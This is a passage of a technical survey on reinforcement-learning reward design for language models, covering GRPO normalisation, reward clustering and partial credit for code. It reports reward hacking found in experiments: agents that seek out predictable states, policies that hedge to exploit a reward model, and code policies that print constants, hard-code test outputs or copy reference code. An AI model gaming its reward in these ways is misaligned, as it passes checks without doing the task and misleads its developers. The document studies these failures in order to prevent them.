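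The other variant, Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), keeps the division by the group's standard deviation but discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more prompts to replace them. The discarded groups have zero advantages, so replacing them means that every group in the batch contributes to training. The drawback is that DAPO has to generate responses that it then throws away. Its filter removes only exact ties, so it would not catch a group with rewards of 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97. Both variants include other changes, such as Dr. GRPO's treatment of response length.

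### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

The case against dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards is strongest when rewards are graded and noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as true quality plus an error. GRPO divides by the spread of the two combined, so every prompt has the same influence on training no matter how much of its spread is error. If a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, they account for 1% of the variance in rewards on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, but 80% on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05. The division makes typical advantages equally large on both prompts, whereas without it those on the second would be about a ninth as large as those on the first.

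Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 user prompts with scores from a reward model. Leaving out the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on the creative-writing prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 61.1% to 68.1%. With two other rewards, which combined quality with a bonus for responses unlike the others in the group, leaving out the division raised AlpacaEval win rates by 3.5 and 5.3 points, though one of the two lost 0.9 points on Arena-Hard. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

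These results fit the noise explanation but don't isolate noise as the cause. The division also changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, and that alone might affect win rates.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt. The safe step size depends on the objective's curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the policy moves. For right-or-wrong rewards and a simplified policy, they prove that a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate. Prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 therefore have little curvature and tolerate larger steps. Because $p$ changes as the policy moves, they also derive a bound that holds throughout a small region around the current policy. This bound is proportional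 to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation of the reward, so dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt roughly the step size that its curvature allows.

The convergence bound for GRPO is 2.5 times the average standard deviation of the rewards, multiplied by the bound for training without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO therefore has the better guarantee when that average is below 0.4, which is the standard deviation at a success rate of 20% or 80%. In experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly in the middle of training, when the standard deviation varied most between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the results with and without it were statistically indistinguishable.

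The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Ge and colleagues assume deterministic rewards and exact gradients, so their theory has no noise for the division to amplify. They also assume that each question has a single correct answer and that updates for different prompts don't interfere. Li and colleagues deal with reward-model scores, which always contain some error. The evidence favours leaving the division out for such scores. The choice seems to matter much less for right-or-wrong mathematics answers, and a small model may benefit from keeping the division there.

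### Potential-based shaping

Noise tends to average out over many samples. A small reward that the policy can influence is more dangerous. Developers often add such rewards along the way when success is rare, because an agent that must perform dozens of actions before learning whether it has succeeded gets very little information per attempt. These extra rewards can distract the agent from the task. If a robot earns a point for every step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping back, it can earn points forever by walking back and forth.

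Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, avoids this. The designer assigns every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the door, and the agent earns the change in potential at each step. A step forward earns a point and a step back costs one. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

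If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent's actions can't change its starting state. The extra reward therefore adds the same amount to every course of action, so whichever was best before is still best. This holds only if the potential is a fixed function of the state, one the agent can't alter by changing its behaviour.

### Agents that sought out a dark room

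Philosophers and neuroscientists have asked why an animal that tries to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes language-model agents that did something much like staying in that room when trained with GRPO.

The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which an agent earned 10 for completing the task within 50 moves and 0 otherwise. Invalid actions cost 0.1. Before each move the agent also predicted what it would observe next: where it would be, whether it would see any objects, and what state containers would be in. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent then earned

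$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

These rewards add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, so the most they could contribute to an episode was 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. They resemble potential-based shaping, but the guarantee doesn't apply, because $\Phi$ measured the accuracy of the agent's own predictions, which the agent could raise by going where nothing changes.

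Normalisation also removed the effect of the 0.1 limit. When all the attempts in a group fail, their task rewards are identical, so the spread in rewards comes only from the prediction reward and the penalty for invalid actions. If the prediction reward dominates, $\lambda$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels.

Wang's software also treated every move as a separate sample and normalised over all the moves in a group of four episodes, up to 200 in total. It scored each move by its own reward, so the cancellation across the episode gave no protection. The larger pool also made larger advantages possible, because none of $n$ values can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, a limit of 1.73 for four values but about 14 for 200. In failed groups, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in magnitude, compared with about 0.1 without dividing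 by the standard deviation.

The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate reached 34.4% at training step 25, started falling around step 45 and was zero from step 85. The 8-billion model reached zero at step 65 and the smallest at step 30. Every agent eventually predicted its next observation perfectly, used all 50 moves and never completed a task. A collapsed 1.7-billion agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It also made far fewer invalid moves, so a developer who monitored only rule compliance would have seen an improvement.

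As agents kept to predictable places, they succeeded less often, so more groups consisted entirely of failures. In those groups the prediction reward determined the update, which made agents still more predictable. In one run that Wang monitored, the share of such groups rose from a little over half to 100%. Changing $\lambda$ had no effect, as the algebra implies. With values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed. Runs with groups of 8 and 16 episodes also collapsed.

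Changing the normalisation did help. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion model over 140 games at the end of training.

| Reward and normalisation | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Task reward only, ordinary GRPO | 42.9 |
| With prediction reward, ordinary GRPO | 0.7 |
| With prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9 |
| Task reward only, no division | 57.9 |
| With prediction reward, groups of failures discarded | 40.7 |
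| Each reward normalised separately, prediction part capped at 0.1 | 27.9 |

Most of these figures come from single runs with a margin of error of about 8 points, so only the large gaps are meaningful. Leaving out the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still brought no measurable benefit. Discarding failed groups, much as DAPO does, also prevented the collapse. Separate normalisation in the style of GDPO did too, but it left the agent worse than one without the prediction reward, and a second run gave a similar result. This normalisation rescales the prediction reward to the same strength however small the real differences become, and the cap only limits that strength.

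Tests with other algorithms help locate the cause of the collapse, which occurred only where training divided by the spread of a small group of related attempts. The prediction reward caused no collapse under PPO with a critic, with a leave-one-out baseline, or with a method that normalises over the whole batch. It did cause collapse under GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that forms additional groups at the level of single moves but still divides by the spread within each group.

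Wang also replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. In evaluations during training, the success rate was 23.4%, compared with 49.5% without any added reward, but it never got stuck at zero. This supports the argument that amplified noise is harmful and suggests that complete collapse also requires a reward the agent can exploit.

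Saturation can protect training from an auxiliary reward like this one. When agents were rewarded for the confidence they reported in themselves, they soon reported full confidence, which left almost no spread in the reward to amplify, and training did not collapse. The spread persisted with a reward for progress in prediction accuracy, though this reward should also have faded as the agents improved. Accuracy levelled off at 0.92, and success was 32.1%.

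Once an agent had collapsed, Wang found no way to restore it. Wang removed the division after the collapse and trained for another 50 steps, but success stayed at zero. By then every attempt failed and every prediction was correct, so the task reward was the same for all attempts and gave no direction for improvement. Gradually reducing $\lambda$ to zero prevented the collapse when the reduction finished before the decline began, but failed when it came late.

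The prediction task did less harm when Wang removed it from the reward and instead used an additional loss to train the 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce correct predictions. Success rose to between 52% and 69% in three runs. But training on shuffled predictions or random words worked at least as well on average, so the gain did not come from learning about the environment. At 8 billion parameters, two of the three runs trained this way on correct predictions collapsed, so moving the prediction task out of the reward does not always prevent collapse.

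The reward-based failure also appeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where success fell from 60.4% to 1.0% in an easy version and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a hard one. The main experiments all used one family of models and a quarter of the usual training budget. The size of the effect depends on pooling single moves. If training normalised whole episodes in groups of four, $\lambda$ would still cancel in failed groups, but no advantage could exceed 1.73.

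### Learning from groups that are all correct

Groups in which every response is correct lack a training signal, as do groups in which every response fails. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply one in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They selected 4,300 MATH problems that a model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, trained the model on these alone, and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

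Ordinary GRPO still produced small gains, probably because eight correct answers don't prove that a model always succeeds. At a true success rate of 95%, a third of new groups would contain at least one error. The other methods changed the prompts, the responses, the rewards or the advantages:

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B, average score | Qwen3-4B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
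| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Irrelevant information added to prompts | 28.1 | 39.3 |
| Rephrased prompts | 27.4 | 37.4 |
| More random sampling | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Deliberately wrong responses | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Added reward-model score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Added score for quality of reasoning | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Added score for unusual approaches | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Two imaginary zero rewards | 29.2 | 32.9 |
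| Three imaginary zero rewards | 30.7 | 35.9 |

The most successful method prompted the policy to write incorrect solutions and used these for two of the eight responses. Each of the six correct responses has an advantage of +0.58, and each of the two wrong ones has −1.73. The content of the wrong responses mattered. When Yang and colleagues took correct solutions and changed only the final answer, average scores fell to 27.7 and 33.4, below ordinary GRPO. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so this version penalised sound reasoning for a wrong final answer. Having the model continue a partial solution towards a chosen wrong answer gave average scores of 30.3 and 37.3.

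Adding a second score to all-correct groups works much like the prediction reward in Wang's failed groups. Every response already has 1 point for correctness, so the added score alone determines the spread, and its weight cancels out. Giving it a weight of 0.1 therefore doesn't make it secondary in these groups. Depending on the score, the results ranged from a gain of 1.5 points over GRPO to a loss of 3.6 on the 4-billion-parameter model. None of these runs collapsed like Wang's agents, but the reward for unusual approaches left that model slightly worse than before training.

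The imaginary zeros are used only to calculate the mean and standard deviation. They give all eight correct responses the same positive advantage, which rises from about a third with one zero to about 1 with eight. The 4-billion-parameter model scored lower than with ordinary GRPO for every number of zeros tested, and scored 32.4 with eight. The proof about baselines may explain this, because if a policy always answers correctly, giving every response an equal advantage amounts to choosing a bad baseline, which adds nothing on average but makes single updates noisier. If the policy sometimes fails, the equal advantage pushes it towards correct answers, but only weakly.

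Deliberately wrong responses also helped when only some of the training problems were saturated. When 40% were, the average score rose from 38.0 under GRPO to 39.8. The benefit was less convincing on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the average rose from 25.0 to 25.6 but scores fell on five of the eight benchmarks. A policy told to make mistakes may not make the same ones it makes by accident, and penalising the deliberate mistakes would then do little to prevent the accidental ones.

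## Using fewer grades

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight answers that a test marks as all correct, but a reward model would almost always give those same answers different scores. Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, give an example about Wimbledon in which one reward model's scores for equally correct answers range from −1.3 to −19.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies odds of 66 million to one that a labeler would prefer the top answer to the bottom one. Training on these scores reinforces some correct answers and discourages others. Because GRPO divides by the group's spread, the effect would be just as strong if the scores were much closer together. Viswanathan and colleagues call this fault oversensitivity and propose replacing the score with a small number of grades.

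### Ranking well and separating equals

Most benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy on pairs in which one response is better than the other. Such pairs can't show how a reward model treats responses of equal quality, so Viswanathan and colleagues use two measures. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response, $r$ its score and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance below which a difference in scores doesn't count. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than the tolerance:

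$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) - r(b) > \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within the tolerance of each other:

$$S(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Suppose two good answers score 9 and 6 and two bad ones score 4 and 1. Both good answers score higher than both bad ones, so discriminative ability is 100% at a tolerance of zero. But specificity, $S$, is zero because the two good answers have different scores, and so do the two bad ones. Oversensitivity, $1 - S$, is therefore 100%. Any score that varies continuously has this problem, since exact ties almost never occur.

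### Why a threshold can beat the raw score

The main theoretical result is easiest to derive when answers are either good or bad. Scores are scaled so that bad answers average 0 and good answers average 1, and each score includes an independent error distributed uniformly between −½ and ½. Bad answers then score between −½ and ½ and good ones between ½ and 1½, so the raw score never ranks a bad answer above a good one.

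The difference $\delta$ between two errors lies between −1 and 1 and has density $1 - |\delta|$. Two equally good answers are within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability $2\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$. A good answer fails to beat a bad one by more than $\varepsilon$ only if $\delta \le \varepsilon - 1$, which has probability $\varepsilon^2/2$. The average of the two measures is therefore

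$$\frac{D(\varepsilon) + S(\varepsilon)}{2} = \frac{1 + 2\varepsilon - \tfrac{3}{2}\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

The best tolerance is $\varepsilon = 2/3$, where the derivative is zero and the average is 5/6. A threshold at ½, which gives 1 to every answer above it and 0 to every answer below it, gets both measures exactly right.

| Reward | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
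| Raw score, tolerance 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Raw score, tolerance 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| Raw score, tolerance 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| Raw score, tolerance 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Threshold at ½ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tolerance exists only in the measurement. GRPO acts on every difference, however small, so the first row describes its situation best.

The result requires finitely many levels of quality, and errors small enough that the scores of neighbouring levels don't overlap. This is a reasonable assumption for factual questions, where many answers are equally correct, but a doubtful one for essays, where quality probably varies continuously and few pairs are equally good. The calculation also assumes that errors vary by the same amount at every level.

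When errors are normally distributed, the scores of good and bad answers overlap, so the threshold misclassifies some answers. If the gap is four times the standard deviation of the error, the raw score ranks a good answer above a bad one 99.8% of the time, while the threshold separates them 95.5% of the time. If the gap is twice the standard deviation, the figures are 92% and 71%. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the threshold still has the better average at every noise level and every tolerance smaller than the gap, though the advantage is sometimes only about one percentage point.

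The average of specificity and discriminative ability is a questionable measure of how well a reward can train a policy. A reward that gives every response the same grade can't train a policy, but it averages 50% because its specificity is 100% and its discriminative ability is zero. A raw score that ranks perfectly at zero tolerance can train a policy, yet it has the same average.

### Grouping scores into clusters

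In practice nobody knows where the levels of quality lie, and they may differ from prompt to prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore estimate the grades separately for each group of responses, without retraining the reward model:

1. The reward model scores every response in the group.
2. It scores each response four more times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units. The standard deviation of these scores, $\sigma_i$, serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
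3. The program treats each score as normally distributed, so the difference between two scores has variance $\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2$. It calculates the probability that the difference is smaller than a tolerance $\Delta$.
4. It merges responses into clusters, on the condition that this probability exceeds a chosen level $p^*$ for every pair in a cluster.
5. Each cluster receives a whole number as its reward, according to the rank of its average score.

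For example, four responses might have scores of 12, 9, 3 and −8, each with a standard deviation of 2. With $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$, the first two merge because they have a 99% chance of lying within 10 points of each other. The third has a 92% chance of being that close to the second but only a 64% chance of being that close to the first, so it stays separate, as does the fourth. The rewards are 3, 3, 2 and 1. If the scores had been 12, 11, 10 and 9, all four responses would have merged and received zero advantage under GRPO. Without merging, the top and bottom responses would have received advantages of +1.34 and −1.34.

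Using ranks also limits the reward for an exploit. A response that scores 100 through an exploit gets only one grade more than the cluster below it. It still gets the highest reward in the group, so training still favours it.

The tolerance and the required probability need tuning for each reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues tuned them on 13 handwritten prompts whose responses they had sorted into sets of equal quality. For Skywork V1 and V2, two open reward models, they chose $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$. With these values, two scores 18 points apart can never share a cluster, however uncertain the reward model is, so the top and bottom Wimbledon answers would still get different grades. Clustering slowed training from about 64 to 56 prompts per minute.

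It is unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributes. Using 3, 4, 8 or 12 dropout passes gave almost identical results, as would be expected if the results depended mainly on $\Delta$. A run with a fixed tolerance and no dropout would show whether they do. In the same test, Skywork V1 had a specificity of 43.6% with the default four passes, compared with 52.5% in the main comparison, and the appendix doesn't explain the difference.

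### Tests on tied answers

In the Ties section of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, a prompt can have several correct answers and has at least three incorrect ones. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all incorrect answers as equally bad. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at 10% of the spread, which worked best for the raw scores in most cases. The last two columns of the table give the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to score above every incorrect one.

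| Reward model | Discriminative ability (%), raw → clustered | Specificity (%), raw → clustered | Accuracy (%), raw | Accuracy (%), clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 | 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 | 36.3 |

All four models' raw scores differed on more than half of the equal pairs. Clustering raised the average of the two measures for every model, by 1.5 points for Skywork V2 and by 11.4 for GRM. The fall in accuracy is less serious than it looks, because a single tie between a correct and an incorrect answer is enough to fail a prompt. But clustering also lowered GRM's discriminative ability by 14 points, which is a real loss of information.

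Averaging four dropout scores, a form of ensembling, didn't raise any model's average. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores raised Skywork V1's average slightly, from 70.8% to 71.6%, but lowered the average for the other three models. Neither method creates many ties, because averaging leaves the scores continuous and clipping gives equal scores only to responses at the extremes.

### A reward for hedging

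Viswanathan and colleagues next tested whether clustering limits how much policies exploit a known flaw. They collected responses to prompts with precise, checkable instructions and paired them for comparison. Most pairs had a correct and an incorrect response in the same tone. In the rest, both responses were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained one reward model with 10% hedging pairs and another with 20%, and then trained policies on each.

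Policies trained on the raw score with 20% hedging pairs first got better at following instructions, then hedged more and more while their correctness fell. One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. After 112 steps, a policy trained on the raw score inserted "possibly" throughout its answer. A policy trained with clustering answered, with less hedging, that the place was a casino, and its answer was identical at steps 64 and 112.

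With the raw score, correctness also declined at 10%, though less severely. Clipping worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping may have suppressed the main reward rather than the exploit. This could happen if correctness accounted for the extreme scores, which clipping flattens, and hedging accounted for differences in the middle, which clipping leaves unchanged.

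The experiment favors the method because its designers knew which responses were equally good and made hedging the smaller part of the reward. If a flaw adds more to the score than real improvements do, clustering will separate responses by the flaw.

### Training with four reward models

In a more realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues used the four reward models from the Ties comparison to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts. Half the prompts came from instruction-following and mathematics datasets and half from ordinary chat. They compared raw and clustered scores at two KL coefficients, with three runs for each combination, and tested the policies on instruction following (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). They did not include clipping or ensembling in this comparison.

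Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the paper counts the other 14 as ties. The table gives the MATH scores in percent, with standard deviations. The untrained model scored 47.2 on MATH, 77.3 on GSM8K and 77.5 on IFEval.

| Reward model | Raw, $\beta = 0.01$ | Clustered, $\beta = 0.01$ | Raw, $\beta = 0.05$ | Clustered, $\beta = 0.05$ |
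|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

On MATH, clustering mostly reduced the harm done by training. It helped most with ArmoRM, and with GRM at the lower KL coefficient. In these cases, training on the raw score left the policy well below its starting point, and training on the clustered score left it below by a smaller margin. For GRM, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 improved the raw-score result by 9.0 points, more than the 6.4 points gained from clustering.

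The claim that clustering never made results worse depends on the significance test. With Skywork V2 at $\beta = 0.05$, one of the three clustered runs failed because the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The average dropped by 18 points, but the runs varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Three runs are too few to rule out that clustering sometimes causes such failures, though some runs on raw scores failed the same way.

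### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Merging scores usually reduces their variance, and there is a good argument that a reward needs variance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model teaches slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to write. The reason lies in the policy gradient. If every likely response scores close to the average, all the advantages are small and the policy hardly moves. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

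$$\big(\text{average variance of the reward on a prompt}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time. The bound applies to any measure of reward, including true quality.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's score as true quality and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. They fitted five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and those from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed version of the true score, which kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. Including the true score, there were seven rewards, all on a common scale, and the table shows four of them.

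| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True score | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true score | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed score raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the fitted models worked better than training on the true score. Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. This is a small sample, and one of the models was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, which helps explain the negative correlation.

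On this evidence, removing differences between scores should slow learning. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters. The total variance of a score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid u]\big)}_{\text{between levels of quality}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid u)\big]}_{\text{among equals}}$$

In the uniform-noise case with equal numbers of good and bad answers, the first part is 1/4 and the second is 1/12. A well-placed threshold removes the second part and keeps all of the first. If every answer to a prompt is good, the first part is zero, and all the variance the threshold removes is error.

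Some of Razin and colleagues' own results support this reply. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in true quality, higher than variance alone. Of the four public reward models they tried, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest increase in its own score, but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. They found that with longer training on a fitted reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall through reward hacking. Their measure of true quality, ArmoRM, may also be oversensitive, since it had the lowest specificity of the four models in the Ties test.

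Differences in reward between equally good responses are especially harmful when they follow a pattern that the policy can learn. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, examined five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the style of particular language models. A preference for long answers doesn't average out like the independent errors assumed in the uniform-noise calculation. Dropout may not detect it either, because a reward model can favour length consistently, so that its scores vary little between dropout passes. Clustering then helps only if the bonus for length is smaller than the tolerance.

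Neither paper's experiments directly test the other paper's claim. Razin and colleagues' main runs subtracted a leave-one-out baseline but didn't divide by the group's spread. Viswanathan and colleagues used GRPO, which does divide by the spread and so would undo a uniform compression of the scores. Under GRPO, slow learning from clustered rewards is more likely to come from groups whose scores all fall into one cluster, because those groups produce no update.

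### Misplaced thresholds and lost distinctions

The perfect result in the uniform-noise case requires the threshold to lie exactly between good and bad. If it is too high by a fraction $t$ of the gap, a share $t$ of the good answers get the bad grade. Discriminative ability falls to $1 - t$, and two good answers get different grades with probability $2t(1-t)$. With an error of a quarter of the gap, these figures are 75% and 37.5%. If there are as many pairs of good answers as of bad ones, an error of more than 18% of the gap lowers the average below the raw score's best value of 5/6. The mistakes are also large, because two almost identical responses on either side of the threshold differ by a whole grade.

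The median of each group is a convenient threshold, but it can work badly. If six of eight answers are good, two of the good ones fall in the lower half with the bad ones. If all eight are good, four still fail, and GRPO gives the two halves advantages of +1 and −1. In the Ties test, Viswanathan and colleagues found that this method had the lowest average for all four reward models, with a discriminative ability of only 66 to 68%.

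Too few grades can also hide progress. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that coarser rewards may slow learning and lower the best performance a policy reaches. Suppose answers can be wrong, half right or right, and the tolerance is so wide that wrong and half-right answers fall in the same cluster. A policy that can't yet produce a right answer then gets the same grade for everything it writes, so the reward can't train it to move from wrong answers to half-right ones.

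## Partial credit for programs that fail their tests

In programming tasks, developers usually run a program on a set of tests, each with an input and the expected output, and give a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) still describes this as the standard reward.

On hard problems, the policy seldom learns from this all-or-nothing reward. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, every program earns 0 in 85% of groups of 16, and those groups produce no update. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way and found that 60 to 70% of groups had identical rewards. In such a group, a program with a syntax error and one that misses a single unusual case may both earn 0.

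Developers commonly give partial credit either for the share of tests passed or for reaching stages such as running without an error. Rewarding the share of tests passed also reduces the effect of mistakes in the tests. If one of 50 tests expects the wrong output, a correct program earns 0.98 instead of the 0 it would earn under an all-or-nothing rule. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) presents a reward designed with such faulty tests in mind.

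### A reward of 0.2 for running without an error

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) wanted to make models better at programming languages with little training data, such as Lua and Fortran. They trained Qwen 3 4B with GRPO on 5,369 competition problems, with 32 programs per group and an all-or-nothing reward. In a separate experiment with Lua, a program that finished without an error but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2, while passing every test still earned 1.

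The policy learned to collect the 0.2 partial credit. During training, the average reward from partial credit rose faster than the average from full passes. Many responses contained a program presented as a "draft" answer that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0" for every input. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed every test after training.

| Reward in training | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
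|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With partial credit, run 1 | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With partial credit, run 2 | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The LiveCodeBench gap may be partly noise, because two other runs with the ordinary reward and the same settings scored 19.87 and 21.58. The Codeforces gap of 9 to 11 points is harder to attribute to noise, although the held-out set has only 105 problems. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs for passing only the public tests, which are the examples shown in the problem statement. Policies then tended to write the expected outputs directly into the program.

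### When a constant pays better than an attempt

A program that prints "0" almost never crashes, so it earns 0.2 with near certainty. An honest attempt can earn 1, but it can also crash and earn nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that an honest attempt passes every test, $s$ the share of failed attempts that crash, and $c$ the partial credit. The attempt then earns on average

$$p + (1-p)(1-s)\,c$$

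If it passes 10% of the time and otherwise crashes half the time, this is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.19$. The constant earns 0.20. The attempt pays better only if

$$c < \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,s}$$

| Success rate | Break-even credit if half of failures crash | Break-even credit if all failures crash |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.001 |

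A credit below the success rate is therefore always small enough, whatever the crash rate. But success rates vary by problem, and the policy can attempt some problems while printing a constant on others. Before training, Qwen 3 4B solved 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua. An average like this usually combines problems the model often solves with many it almost never solves. For the unsolved ones, any fixed credit is too large unless attempts never crash, and these are the problems developers introduced partial credit for.

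In the example, a program that attempts the problem and prints "0" if it hits an error would earn $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, provided that it could catch every error. That is more than it would earn by just printing a constant, and full correctness still has the highest reward. But a policy learns from the programs it samples, and a constant is much easier to find than a correct solution with error handling.

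With GRPO, lowering the credit $c$ helps less than one would expect from the condition. In a group without a full pass, the only rewards are 0 and $c$, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which cancels $c$. At a success rate of 1%, 72% of groups of 32 have no full pass. A credit of 0.005 would meet the condition at that success rate, but in these groups it would produce the same updates as a credit of 0.2.

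*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write fast code for graphics processors, describes a similar problem. A small model often copied the reference implementation instead of writing new code. When it couldn't produce correct code of its own, the copies were probably the only programs with a positive reward, and normalisation reinforced them strongly. The researchers switched to a more capable model and later gave zero reward to programs that still used the reference library's functions.

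### Credit for the share of tests passed

A constant that matches none of the expected outputs earns nothing when the reward is the share of tests passed. But some shortcuts do pass tests. Let $C$ be the reward for a shortcut, $F$ the average reward for a failed honest attempt and $M$ the reward for passing every test. If a failed attempt earns less than the shortcut, an honest attempt pays better when

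$$p > \frac{C - F}{M - F}$$

Suppose a problem has yes-or-no answers and "no" is right for 60% of the tests. A program that always prints "no" earns 0.6. If honest attempts earn 1 when they succeed and 0.3 on average when they fail, they have to succeed about 43% of the time to earn as much.

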